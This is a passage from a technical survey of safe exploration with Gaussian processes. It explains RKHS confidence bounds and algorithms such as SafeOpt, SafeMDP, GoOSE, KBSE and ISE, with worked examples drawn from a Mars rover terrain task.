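The square of the last norm is k(x, x) − 2Σ wᵢk(x, xᵢ) + ΣΣ wᵢwⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), which equals σ²(x) for the GP's weights. The inequality therefore holds with β = B. Kanagawa and colleagues describe it as a standard result on interpolation, where σ(x) is called the power function. The inequality involves no probability, because there is no noise and f is a fixed function.

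If the prior variance is 1, then far from all readings μ(x) is 0 and σ(x) is 1, so the inequality becomes |f(x)| ≤ B. Therefore the norm bound alone limits f everywhere, even before the agent has measured anything.

### Two functions with the same safe data

When the agent knows f exactly throughout S, σ(x) has fallen to the irreducible η(x), and the error bar is B·η(x). No method that relies only on the norm bound can guarantee a smaller error bar for every possible f.

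To see why, fix a place x outside S with η(x) > 0, and let c(z) be the posterior covariance between f(z) and f(x) given all of S. This covariance is zero for every z in S, because the values there are already known. At z = x it equals η²(x). As a function of z, it is k(·, x) minus its best approximation from S, so its norm is η(x). The function

g(z) = B·c(z)/η(x)

therefore has norm B, is zero throughout S, and equals B·η(x) at x. Its negative, −g, has the same norm and is also zero throughout S, but equals −B·η(x) at x.

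Whether the true function is g or −g, every noise-free reading from S is zero. Any rule for estimating f(x) therefore gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong by at least B·η(x) in one of them. Noisy readings don't help, since they have the same distribution under both functions.

For a safe half-line and the exponential kernel, g peaks at x and falls to zero at the border. If B = 2 and x is one lengthscale outside the half-line, the two functions equal 1.86 and −1.86 at x. With the Mars rover's kernel and the same B, two height profiles along a straight line can both equal the prior mean up to the rover's position. Seven metres further on, one is 5.2 metres above the prior mean and the other 5.2 metres below.

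If the readings are not all zero, they account for part of the norm, and the error bar shrinks. The estimate μ and the remainder f − μ are orthogonal in the RKHS, so ‖f‖² = ‖μ‖² + ‖f − μ‖². We can therefore replace the multiplier B with √(B² − ‖μ‖²). For a single reading of 1.2 with B = 2 and a prior variance of 1, the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.6. This is again the smallest possible value, because adding a suitably scaled g to μ, or subtracting it, gives two functions of norm B that both fit the readings.

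### Noisy readings at places the agent chooses

With noise εᵢ in each reading, the error has two parts:

f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − Σ wᵢf(xᵢ)] − Σ wᵢεᵢ.

The first part is still at most B·σ(x). The second is harder to bound because the agent uses earlier readings to decide where to measure next. A reading that happens to be too high can draw the agent in one direction, so the measured places depend on past noise, and formulas that assume the places were fixed in advance no longer apply.

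A second use of Cauchy-Schwarz separates the noise from the choice of x. With τ² for the noise variance that the GP assumes and ε for the list of noise values,

|Σ wᵢεᵢ| ≤ (σ(x)/τ) · √(εᵀK(K + τ²I)⁻¹ε).

The square root depends only on the measured places and their noise, so a bound on it also bounds the noise error at every place at once, including places outside S.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, obtain such a limit by forming, for any function u, a product that gains a factor with each new reading, like a gambler's wealth after each round. The product starts at 1, and its expected value never rises, provided the agent chooses each place before the noise there occurs. Averaging these products over functions u drawn from a GP gives a single process that becomes large when the accumulated noise is large. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such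 a process ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

The general form of the result is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error bars hold at all places and all times with

β = B + (ρ/τ) · √(log det(I + K/τ²) + 2 log(1/δ)).

Here ρ is the scale of the true noise, which need not match the τ that the GP assumes. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, give a simpler proof and trace the inequality behind it to Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which most related work had overlooked. The determinant depends only on where the agent has measured, so a program can calculate it during the run. Its logarithm is at most 2γ, where γ is the information gain for noise variance τ².

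Hübotter and colleagues combine a bound of this type with their result on irreducible uncertainty to cover places outside S. If the agent chooses its measurements well, the error at x is at most β times the sum of η(x) and a term that shrinks as measurements accumulate.

### How large the multiplier is

Turchetta and colleagues based the guarantee for their rover algorithm, SafeMDP, on an older theorem by Niranjan Srinivas and colleagues. Its interval is μ ± √β_t·σ, with

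β_t = 2B + 300γ_t log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of readings and B, unlike elsewhere in this section, bounds the squared norm. Chowdhury and Gopalan's version is

β = B + ρ√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))),

with B bounding the norm itself. It requires the GP's noise variance to be 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of readings, whatever the true noise is.

The table below compares the multipliers of σ(x) for 100 readings, with γ = 10, δ = 0.01, a norm of 2 and true noise of scale 0.1.

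| Bound | Noise variance in the GP | Multiplier of σ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Older bound, used for SafeMDP | 0.01 | 1,531 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 1.02 | 2.6 |
| General form | 0.01 | 7.4 |

With the older multiplier, an agent can certify very little beyond the region it already knows is safe. Suppose f equals 1 at the border of a safe half-line, the threshold is 0, and the agent has complete knowledge of S. Under the exponential kernel, it could certify places only up to about 0.0000002 lengthscales beyond the border. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls the older bound "quite loose".

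The step from 1,531 to 2.6 overstates the improvement, because the GP's noise variance also affects σ(x). Raising the noise variance reduces β but gives each reading less weight in the model. It also reduces γ, so using γ = 10 in every row is a simplification.

The earlier example, with one reading of 2, a Gaussian kernel and a threshold of 0, shows the effect. With B = 3, ρ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a GP noise variance of 0.01, the general formula gives β = 6.7, and the certified set ends at 0.27 lengthscales, compared with 0.82 for the multiplier of 2 used before. Raising the GP noise variance to 1 lowers β to 3.3, but the agent then can't certify any place. Even where it measured, the estimate is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, which puts the lower bound below the threshold.

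With many readings, a large GP noise variance works better. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 readings at the border of a safe half-line, with the exponential kernel, B = 2 and the same ρ and δ. One lengthscale outside the border, a noise variance of 0.01 gives an error bar of ±6.3, worse than the ±2 from the norm bound alone. A variance of 100 gives ±1.90, close to the ±1.86 that no method can improve on. The larger variance nearly removes the noise term in β, and there are enough readings for the model to still estimate the border value well.

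Whitehouse and colleagues use the same freedom for GP-UCB, an algorithm that seeks the maximum of f by always measuring where μ(x) + βσ(x) is largest. They let the GP's noise variance grow with the planned number of readings, at a rate that depends on the kernel's smoothness. They can then prove that, under Matérn kernels, the algorithm's average shortfall from the maximum tends to zero, which earlier analyses had not shown in general. They also report Tor Lattimore's result that the dependence on γ in inequalities of this kind cannot be improved in general.

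Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of had replaced the proven multiplier, β, with a heuristic, which voids the guarantee. They propose calculating β from the determinant instead, and cite experiments in which a similar formula often gave error bars not much wider than those from the usual heuristics.

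Turchetta and colleagues openly substitute a multiplier of √2 in their rover experiment, aiming for safety at each iteration rather than over the whole run. If the GP is the right model, a step whose lower bound lies exactly at the threshold has about an 8 per cent chance of being unsafe.

### The conditions

The guarantee for noisy readings depends on four conditions, none of which the agent can fully verify from inside S. A later section describes what happens when they fail.

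The first condition is that f belongs to the RKHS of the kernel used in the formulas. The proof starts from the reproducing property, which applies only to functions in that space. On a line, for example, a function with a sharp crease can belong to the RKHS of the exponential kernel but not to that of the Matérn 3/2 kernel, whose functions have continuous derivatives.

B must also be at least as large as the norm of f. Noise-free readings can show that B is too small, because ‖f‖ is never less than ‖μ‖, but not that it is large enough, because f may change sharply outside S. Fiedler and colleagues consider this condition a central obstacle to real-world use, because engineers rarely know enough in advance to derive B. They propose a method whose safety depends instead on a limit on how steeply f can change.

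The noise ε must be sub-Gaussian with a known scale ρ. This means that, given everything that happened before, the expected value of exp(sε) is at most exp(s²ρ²/2) for every number s. Mean-zero noise qualifies if it is Gaussian with standard deviation ρ or if it always stays between −ρ and ρ. A sensor that reads systematically too high does not qualify, because its errors don't average to zero. The older theorem requires a fixed limit on the size of every error, which excludes Gaussian noise.

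Finally, the kernel and its parameters must be fixed before the agent starts. If the agent refits the lengthscale to its readings, the kernel depends on the noise, so the betting argument no longer applies. Refitting also changes which functions a given B allows. Under the Gaussian kernel, B = 3 can be enough for the cliff described earlier if the drop takes a full lengthscale, but not if it takes half of one. If the agent refitted the lengthscale from one metre to two, such a drop over one metre would take only half a lengthscale, and the error bars would no longer be guaranteed to hold.

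This last condition conflicts with common statistical advice. Kanagawa and colleagues point out that a GP's intervals are not well calibrated unless f is a draw from the specified GP, and they recommend choosing the kernel or its parameters from the data, for example by maximum likelihood. An agent that follows this advice may get more realistic error bars, but the proof no longer applies to them. The proof does apply if the agent keeps its parameters fixed, but the guarantee then depends on how good its initial guess was.

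### A random function or a fixed one

All the bounds so far treat f as fixed, so the probability 1 − δ refers only to the noise. They hold for every function that meets the conditions.

In the Bayesian reading, f is a random draw from the GP. If the noise is also Gaussian with the assumed variance, then f(x), given the readings, is normally distributed with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The interval μ(x) ± 1.96σ(x) then contains f(x) with 95 per cent probability, whether or not the agent has been near x. This holds even though the agent chose its places in response to earlier readings, and it requires no norm bound.

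An agent that has to judge thousands of places needs more than 95 per cent coverage at each one. The rover's map has 8,400 squares. Dividing the permitted failure probability equally among them is enough to cover all their heights at once with a probability of 99 per cent, and gives a multiplier of about 4.9. Extending the guarantee over 100 successive readings raises the multiplier to about 5.7.

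These multipliers are much smaller than a fixed-function guarantee would need for the same kind of terrain, because functions drawn from a GP have very large RKHS norms. Given n noise-free readings of a function at different places, the smallest squared norm of any function that fits them is yᵀK⁻¹y, which averages n for random draws from the GP. This average grows without limit as n increases, so with infinitely many places to measure, draws generally lie outside the RKHS. On the rover's finite grid, every height map has a finite norm, but a typical draw has a norm of about √8,400, or 92. A fixed-function bound that covers such a terrain needs a multiplier of at least 92, compared with 5.7 in the Bayesian reading.

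The two readings differ in how they treat functions that agree throughout S. Measurements from S fit g and −g equally well. In the fixed-function reading, the error bar must therefore include both. In the Bayesian reading, the prior determines how probable each possible value of f(x) is. If every measurement from S is zero, the model gives a probability of about 5 per cent that f(x) is more than 2η(x) from zero, but no measurement from S can confirm this figure.

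If a company sends rovers to many sites and the GP describes the variety of those sites well, the Bayesian probability predicts how often the error bars will fail across the fleet. For one rover on one hill, the probability reflects how plausible the modeller finds different hills. The fixed-function guarantee applies to that particular hill, but only if B is large enough, which the modeller also has to judge.

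### Recent extensions

The noise term in β uses one scale ρ for all readings. If a sensor is precise on flat ground and poor on rough ground, ρ has to be large enough for the rough ground, and the precise readings count for less than they should. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves a Bernstein-type inequality, which uses the variance of the noise instead of a single worst-case scale. Such inequalities usually require a limit on the total variance that is fixed in advance. The paper instead lets the agent update this limit from past data, which suits an agent that doesn't know beforehand where it will measure. The inequality is also dimension-free, so it remains useful for kernels whose function spaces have infinitely many dimensions.

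*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (Oliveira, 2026) extends confidence bounds of this kind to models that are not GPs, including neural networks of finite width. Oliveira uses a kernel on the model's parameters to construct an RKHS that contains every function the model can represent. If the model is smooth enough, this space lies inside the RKHS of a Matérn kernel. The trained model's error can then be bounded using the standard deviation of a GP with that kernel.

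The result covers networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, if their inputs and parameters are bounded and training penalises complexity. However, the lemma that connects the two spaces shows that a finite conversion factor exists but does not give its size. This is enough for proofs about long-run performance, Oliveira's main aim. An agent at the border of S would need to know the factor's size before it could use such a bound to decide whether to cross.

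## How an agent extends the region it may enter

If the error bars hold at unvisited places, an agent can enlarge its region without ever measuring outside the part it has certified. SafeOpt, the search algorithm by Sui and colleagues, does this in a loop that many later methods share:

1. Start from a seed set of places that the agent knows to be safe.
2. Compute the lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x) and the upper bound μ(x) + βσ(x).
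3. Certify the places where the lower bounds guarantee a value of at least h.
4. Choose a place inside the certified set and measure there.
5. Update the model with the new reading and go back to step 2.

In the earlier example with a Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 1, h = 0 and β = 2, a single reading of 2 at x = 0 gave a certified set that ended at 0.82. Suppose the agent now measures at 0.8, just inside the edge. A reading of 1.5 extends the certified set to 1.36. A reading of 0.5 extends it only to 0.93, because the function is falling towards the threshold.

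SafeOpt keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound it has computed so far for each place. If the error bars hold in every round, the true value lies inside all the intervals, so the agent can safely use their intersection. As a result, the certified set never shrinks. The disadvantage is that when an error bar is wrong, the place stays in the set even if a later reading lowers its estimate.

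Two kinds of certified places are worth measuring. An expander is one where a value as high as the upper bound would let the agent certify somewhere new. A potential maximiser is one whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the certified set, so the maximum could be there. SafeOpt measures the expander or potential maximiser with the widest interval between its bounds. The certified set may stay the same for several rounds while the intervals narrow, then grow once there is enough evidence. The agent can stop when no expander or potential maximiser has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

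### Reaching beyond measured places with a Lipschitz constant

In its original form, SafeOpt does not compare the lower bound at a new place with the threshold. It assumes that f is L-Lipschitz, which means that its values at two places differ by at most L times the distance between them. With l(x) for the lower bound at a certified place x, the agent certifies x' if

l(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h.

For example, if L = 3 and the lower bound at x is 1.5 above the threshold, every place within 0.5 of x is safe.

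A bound B on the RKHS norm implies such a constant for many kernels. By the reproducing property and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ B·√(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x') + k(x', x')).

For the Gaussian kernel with prior variance 1, the right-hand side is at most B·d/ℓ, so L = B/ℓ. The exponential kernel has no such constant, because its RKHS contains functions that are infinitely steep at some points.

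Whether the Lipschitz rule helps depends on β. In the example with one reading, B = 3 gives L = 3. With β = 2, the Lipschitz rule certifies places up to 0.59 away, compared with 0.82 for checking the lower bound at each place directly. With β = 6.7, the value the general formula gave for this example, the Lipschitz rule reaches 0.44 and the direct check only 0.27. An agent can use both rules and certify any place that passes either.

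Researchers disagree about how realistic it is to assume that L is known. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) treats it as known in many cases and uses it to enlarge the certified set. Hübotter and colleagues object that L is typically unknown, that an error in it endangers safety, and that the worst-case value implied by the norm bound is usually too large to allow any expansion. The Mars rover's kernel supports the last objection, because a typical terrain drawn from that model has a norm of about 92, and the inequality above then allows a height difference of 82 metres between neighbouring squares.

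*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) removes L from SafeOpt. The modified algorithm certifies a setting when the lower bound there is above the threshold. To find expanders, it adds an imaginary reading equal to the upper bound at a candidate setting and checks whether the updated model would certify any new settings. Dropping L does not weaken the safety argument, which depends only on valid error bars, but the original proof about how far the agent gets does use L. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety functions, and the robot tries a setting only if it satisfies every constraint.

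### The largest set a cautious learner can certify

Sui and colleagues also ask how far any safe algorithm could get from a given seed. Suppose the agent has learned f to within ε everywhere in a set S. The Lipschitz assumption then lets it certify

R_ε(S) = S together with every x for which some x' in S has f(x') − ε − L·d(x, x') ≥ h.

The agent can explore the new places, learn f there to the same accuracy, and apply the rule again. Repeating this until the set stops growing gives the largest certifiable set, R̄_ε(S₀), where S₀ is the seed set. The highest value of f in this set is the benchmark for SafeOpt. The global maximum would be an unfair benchmark because it may lie where no safe algorithm can go.

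This set is usually smaller than the set of all safe places. On a grid with spacing s, the agent can certify the next place only if f at its current place is at least ε + L·s above the threshold. With L = 3, s = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that margin is 0.4, so if f declines gradually, the agent stops while the next few places are still safe. A grid ten times finer would reduce the margin to 0.13. A safe area on the far side of a wide unsafe strip also stays outside the set.

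Turchetta and colleagues call exploration complete if the final certified set contains R̄_ε(S₀), the set the agent could reach at accuracy ε, and is contained in R̄₀(S₀), the set it could reach with perfect accuracy.

Sui and colleagues state that no algorithm that knows f only to within ε can certify a place outside R̄_ε(S₀). This holds for a learner that generalises only through the Lipschitz constant, but a learner with stronger assumptions may get further, so what counts as complete exploration depends on the assumptions about f. For instance, an agent that knows f everywhere on a safe half-line and assumes a Gaussian kernel could certify every safe place on the line, including those beyond an unsafe stretch. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the largest reachable set without L, as the places the agent could reach from the seed under every well-behaved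 GP.

### Places an agent must travel to

A physician can switch from one stimulation setting to any other, but a rover has to drive through the terrain in between. Turchetta and colleagues model this as a Markov decision process, a set of states with a set of possible actions in each. They assume the process is finite and the agent knows exactly where each action leads, so that only the safety values are unknown.

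Their algorithm, SafeMDP, requires three things of a new state, given a set S that the agent already considers safe:

- **Safe:** the Lipschitz rule certifies the state from what the agent knows about S.
- **Reachable:** a single action leads from some state in S to the new state.
- **Returnable:** a path of any length leads from the new state back to S, and the rule certifies every state on the path.

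Each requirement defines an operator that turns S into a larger set. The agent may add only the states that are in all three sets. Repeating this expansion gives the largest certifiable set for an agent that travels. This set replaces SafeOpt's in the definition of complete exploration.

The crater on the Mars map shows why the return path matters. The rover's threshold penalises only climbs, so it permits driving down into the crater, and the squares just below the rim are one move away. SafeMDP still excludes the crater because every way out is too steep. The same rule can exclude harmless terrain. Suppose a steep descent leads into a valley that the rover could leave by a gentle ramp on the far side. The rover may not enter until it has certified the whole ramp from outside, so if the ramp is too far away to certify, the valley stays unexplored.

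Since the rover's safety depends on its moves between squares, Turchetta and colleagues insert an extra state for each move. The extra state has the move's safety value, and its only action leads to the destination square. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

In each round, SafeMDP updates the certified set, finds the expanders among the states that meet all three requirements, and selects the one with the widest interval. It then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to plan a route that stays within the permitted states. Such a route always exists if safe paths connect the seed states. SafeMDP ignores travel distance when it selects the next measurement, so the rover may have to cross the whole permitted region between two readings.

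### The theorem and its cost

The main theorem combines safety with completeness. It assumes that f is L-Lipschitz, that the bound on its norm is correct, that the noise is bounded and averages to zero, and that the agent uses the large multiplier of the older bound from the previous section. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state, and its exploration is complete after at most t measurements, where t is the smallest number with

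t/(β²γ) ≥ 8N/(ε² log(1 + 1/τ²)).

N is the number of states in R̄₀(S₀), and both β and γ depend on t. The agent needs more measurements if the reachable region is larger, if the required accuracy is higher, or if the kernel allows f to change quickly, which increases γ.

The guaranteed number is far too large to help plan a mission. With 1,000 reachable states, ε = 0.1, a noise variance of 0.01, δ = 0.01 and γ held at 10, t is about 3 × 10¹⁴. The multiplier β accounts for most of its size, but even β = √2 would leave a bound of about 3.5 million. The theorem establishes that the algorithm finishes in finite time, but experiments are needed to tell whether it is fast enough.

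### The Mars experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on the Mars map described earlier, with the same kernel and threshold. The terrain data came from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars. Earlier work on the same task had smoothed the terrain and used 20-metre squares instead of one-metre squares. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe move.

They compared SafeMDP with four simpler strategies. Three of them omit one part of the algorithm each, and the fourth moves at random.

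| Strategy | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| No expanders: measures the most uncertain safe move | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| No return requirement | Soon reached a state without a safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Drove across the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe move |
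| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The strategy without a threshold still checked that the rover could return. This did not help, because Mars is flat in the model of the rover's movements, so every square seems to have a way back. The strategy without expanders, which corresponds to the safe active learning of Schreiter and colleagues, used its measurements on uncertain moves that could not enlarge the certified set.

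The SafeMDP run used different settings from those in the proof, so it did not test the theorem. The rover used the smaller multiplier of √2, certified moves directly from the GP's intervals, and needed the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. Turchetta and colleagues explain that a guarantee over the whole run makes the rover very cautious, because every step beyond the known area uses up part of the permitted failure probability.

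The team had also tuned the kernel's parameters to the one-metre grid. A finer grid would have allowed more cautious parameters, for the same reason as in the grid example above. A team with a terrain model can see which parameters lead to a crash, but for a rover on unmapped ground, the team would have to choose safe parameters beforehand. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the threshold, the return requirement and the expanders each matter on this map, but much weaker evidence that a rover would stay safe on terrain for which nobody had tuned the model.

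### Certifying only what the task needs

SafeOpt and SafeMDP are designed to certify as large a safe region as they can. Hübotter and colleagues point out that SafeOpt expands this region even in directions already known to be suboptimal. If the rover only has to reach a particular rock, it does not need to find the exact edge of the safe area behind it.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, address this with GoOSE, an add-on to any algorithm that ignores safety. That algorithm suggests a place to visit, and the agent goes there if the place is already certified as safe. Otherwise, the agent takes safe measurements that could help certify it, until it either succeeds or finds that even the most favourable values consistent with the data would not be enough. If it fails, the original algorithm has to suggest another place.

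GoOSE maintains two sets. The pessimistic set is computed from the lower bounds and contains the places the agent may visit now. The optimistic set is computed from the upper bounds minus ε and contains the places the agent might still be able to certify as safe. A heuristic ranks the places that are in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one, for example by the length of the path from each to the suggested place. The agent then finds the highest-ranked place that a measurement could certify, and takes that measurement.

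The pessimistic set also grows faster in GoOSE than in SafeMDP. If the lower bound at each place in a row is high enough to certify the next, SafeMDP adds one place per iteration, whereas GoOSE applies the rule repeatedly and adds the whole row in one iteration.

The safety guarantee and the worst-case number of measurements are the same for any heuristic. If the heuristic ranks all places equally, GoOSE selects measurements the same way SafeMDP does. An agent whose task is to map the entire safe area therefore gains little from using GoOSE instead of SafeMDP.

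In 800 simulated grid worlds, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find a first path to a goal. The team also ran 64 scenarios on maps from 16 locations on Mars, divided into 10-metre squares. The table gives the results as percentages of SafeMDP's figures. SEO is an earlier goal-directed algorithm that is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

| | GoOSE | SEO |
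|---|---|---|
| Measurements until the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

SEO's routes are much shorter because it minimises travel distance, while GoOSE minimises the number of measurements. The team suggests that GoOSE could account for travel by giving distant places a lower priority.

These tests used a constant multiplier of 3. They did not use a Lipschitz constant for certification, because such a constant is hard to estimate in practice. The kernel's parameters came from 1,000 noisy measurements at random locations on each map. The team notes that a real mission could get such data from satellite images. The random locations could include slopes that the rover may not climb, so the model had information about correlation in unsafe areas that an agent without such images would lack.

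### When the agent cannot certify any action

All these methods assume that the agent can wait safely while it learns. A moving car or a flying quadrotor must act at every moment, and its model may be too uncertain to show that any action is safe. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) consider the case where the safe states are known but the effect of the controls on the system's motion is not.

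The method uses a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. An action is acceptable if it does not make this function fall too fast, and the permitted rate of fall shrinks as the system approaches the edge. A Gaussian process gives upper and lower bounds on the function's rate of change under each action. If any action is acceptable even at its lower bound, the system takes such an action. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest upper bound, measures the effect and updates the model.

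Capone and colleagues prove that a system that measures often enough will, with high probability, find a certified action before it reaches the edge. The proof assumes that the norm bound is correct, that the system's speed is limited, and that every state has an acceptable action with some margin. In simulation, a car with cruise control needed about six seconds before it could certify its actions throughout, and a quadrotor needed about two. Both took a measurement every hundred-thousandth of a second. At lower rates some runs failed, though fewer than with random exploratory actions. The approach suits systems that can recover from a brief mistake, but the rover cannot undo driving onto a steep slope.

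### Kernels in deep reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying to maximise a reward. Deep reinforcement learning represents the policy with a neural network. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) adds a kernel method to this process. The resulting algorithm, KBSE, trains simulated robots whose states have up to 376 dimensions, but its guarantee is much weaker than SafeMDP's.

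KBSE learns a different kind of barrier function, b, which is low at the start and high in unsafe states. Suppose b is never negative, is at most b₀ at the start and at least b₁ in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average. Then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most

(b₀ + cT)/b₁.

To see why, add c to the current value of b for each step still to come. The expected value of this sum never rises, so Ville's inequality limits the probability that it ever reaches b₁.

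To estimate c, the agent needs the average value of b after each possible action, but it does not know how the robot moves. KBSE therefore estimates this average as a weighted sum of the values of b that followed earlier actions. The weights have the same form as those in the GP's posterior mean, with a kernel that compares state-action pairs. Majumdar and colleagues add a margin for the estimation error. This margin shrinks as data accumulate and depends on a bound on the norm of b.

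The bound covers the policy at the end of training and allows it to fail with a stated probability. During training, the agent may enter unsafe states. According to the published pseudocode, KBSE replaces an action only when the agent is already in an unsafe state, by looking for a similar action that should lead back to safety. The task description specifies the unsafe states, so the agent doesn't have to infer them from safe measurements.

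| Simulated task | Training steps | Violations in training | Guaranteed probability of safety | Average cost per test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50,000 | 4,211 | 0.643 | 7.8 |
| Mountain car | 50,000 | 342 | 0.572 | 18.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 200,000 | 24 | 0.972 | 0 |
| Hopper | 600,000 | 5,250 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Walker | 600,000 | 7,289 | 0.915 | 0 |
| Ant | 600,000 | 105,113 | 0.729 | 0 |
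| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.872 | 0 |

The cost in the last column measures safety violations. On the five larger tasks, KBSE's trained policies had no violations in the test runs, and on four of these tasks KBSE also earned more reward than the four established methods. On the mountain car, KBSE had the highest cost of the five methods, and its guarantee allows a 43 per cent chance of entering an unsafe state at least once in a run. During training, the four-legged ant broke its safety rule about once every six steps, which would be unacceptable for a physical robot that a single violation could destroy.

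The published formula for c also has a problem. It takes a minimum over states, but the barrier condition has to hold in every state, so c must be large enough for the worst one. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the guaranteed probabilities may be too high.

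## Choosing safe measurements that tell most about places outside

SafeOpt and SafeMDP narrow down which safe places are worth measuring and then choose the one with the widest interval. Researchers call choosing the least certain place uncertainty sampling. It adds little computation, because the agent computes σ(x) anyway, and it remains common. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses it to tune a communications network, and *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) plans safe trajectories through states where the model's standard deviations are largest. However, σ(x) measures uncertainty about the function at x itself, so it can be a poor guide to which measurement would be most informative about a place the agent may not enter.

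### Two safe candidates and one target

Suppose the agent may measure at any point x ≤ 0 on a line and wants to know f at a target z = 1. The kernel is Gaussian with length scale ℓ = 1, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance τ² is 0.01. The agent has already taken one reading at −0.5. It can now measure either at the border, at 0, or far inside the safe region, at −3.

A reading at x lowers the variance at z by

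c(x, z)²/(σ²(x) + τ²) = σ²(z) · r² · σ²(x)/(σ²(x) + τ²),

where c(x, z) is the posterior covariance between f(x) and f(z), and r is their posterior correlation. Before the new reading, the variance at the target is 0.896.

| Candidate | Variance there | Correlation with the target | Variance at the target afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.998 | −0.01 | 0.895 |
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.71 | 0.459 |

Uncertainty sampling chooses −3 because the reading at −0.5 has already removed much of the uncertainty about f at the border. But a reading at the border would nearly halve the variance at the target, while one at −3 would hardly change it.

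The last factor in the formula is 0.99 for the candidate at −3 and 0.96 for the one at the border. With such a precise sensor, the choice depends almost entirely on the correlation. The formula squares the correlation, so a strong negative correlation is as useful as an equally strong positive one.

SafeOpt would avoid the mistake in this example. A reading at −3 could not certify any new place as safe, so −3 is not an expander. But among several expanders, SafeOpt picks the most uncertain one, even if another would reveal more about the places beyond the border.

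### Information about whether a place is safe

An agent that wants to extend its certified set doesn't need the exact value of f at an outside place. It needs to know whether that value is above the threshold. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, base their algorithm, ISE, on this question. If p is the probability under the model that z is unsafe, the agent's uncertainty about the answer is the entropy

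H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is 0.69 when both answers are equally probable and falls to zero as the agent becomes sure of either one. ISE measures at the certified place x that maximises

max over z of [H(z) − expected H(z) after a reading at x].

The place z can be anywhere, inside or outside the certified set. The expectation is an average over the values the agent might read at x, and with the exact entropy this average has no closed formula. Bottero and colleagues therefore replace the entropy with

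ln 2 · exp(−m²/(π ln 2)), where m = (μ(z) − h)/σ(z).

The approximation is very close. When the estimate lies one standard deviation from the threshold, the exact entropy is 0.437 and the approximation gives 0.438.

In the example above, suppose the threshold is 0 and the earlier reading was 1. A reading at the border is expected to lower the entropy at the target by 0.18, and a reading at −3 by less than 0.0001. If the earlier reading was 3 instead, the target is already more likely to be safe, and a border reading is expected to lower the entropy by only 0.12. So ISE's choices depend on the measured values, although σ(x) does not.

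ISE's formula also includes the noise at x, so the algorithm can allow for a sensor that is less precise in some places. Bottero and colleagues tested this in nine and ten dimensions with a function that had two equally good maxima and different noise levels in the two halves of the domain. Over 70 runs, ISE came closer to the maximum than methods based on uncertainty sampling, which stayed near the starting point.

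They also compared ISE with StageOpt, a version of SafeOpt that first expands the safe set and then searches for the maximum. On 100 functions drawn from a two-dimensional GP, ISE certified at least as much of the domain as StageOpt did with any Lipschitz constant they tried. ISE did about as well as the variant of SafeOpt that finds expanders without a Lipschitz constant, so in this test much of its advantage may have come from dropping the constant. On a control task with three parameters, ISE and StageOpt performed similarly.

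ISE's convergence theorem is weaker than SafeMDP's. It shows that if the certified set stops growing, the variance eventually falls below any chosen level everywhere inside it. The agent therefore cannot forever ignore an informative part of that set, but the theorem does not show that it certifies everything it could. The guarantee also takes effect only after more than ten billion measurements for a variance of 0.1, with estimates between −2 and 2, a noise variance of 0.01 and γ held at 10.

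### Rules for a chosen set of targets

Hübotter and colleagues study two rules that let the agent specify in advance a set of targets, A, that it wants to learn about. The rules predate their study, and the physicist David MacKay proposed the underlying principle in 1992, but earlier work gave no guarantees for targets outside the sample space.

ITL, short for information-based transductive learning, minimises the entropy of f on A. The entropy here is that of all the target values jointly, so it takes their correlations into account. ITL chooses the x in S that maximises

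½ ln[(σ²(x) + τ²)/(σ²(x | A) + τ²)],

where σ²(x | A) is the variance that would remain at x if the agent also knew f at every target. The formula works because information is symmetric: a reading at x tells as much about the targets as the targets would tell about the reading.

VTL, the variance-based rule, minimises the total variance of the targets. It chooses the x in S that minimises

Σ [σ²(z) − c(x, z)²/(σ²(x) + τ²)], summed over all z in A.

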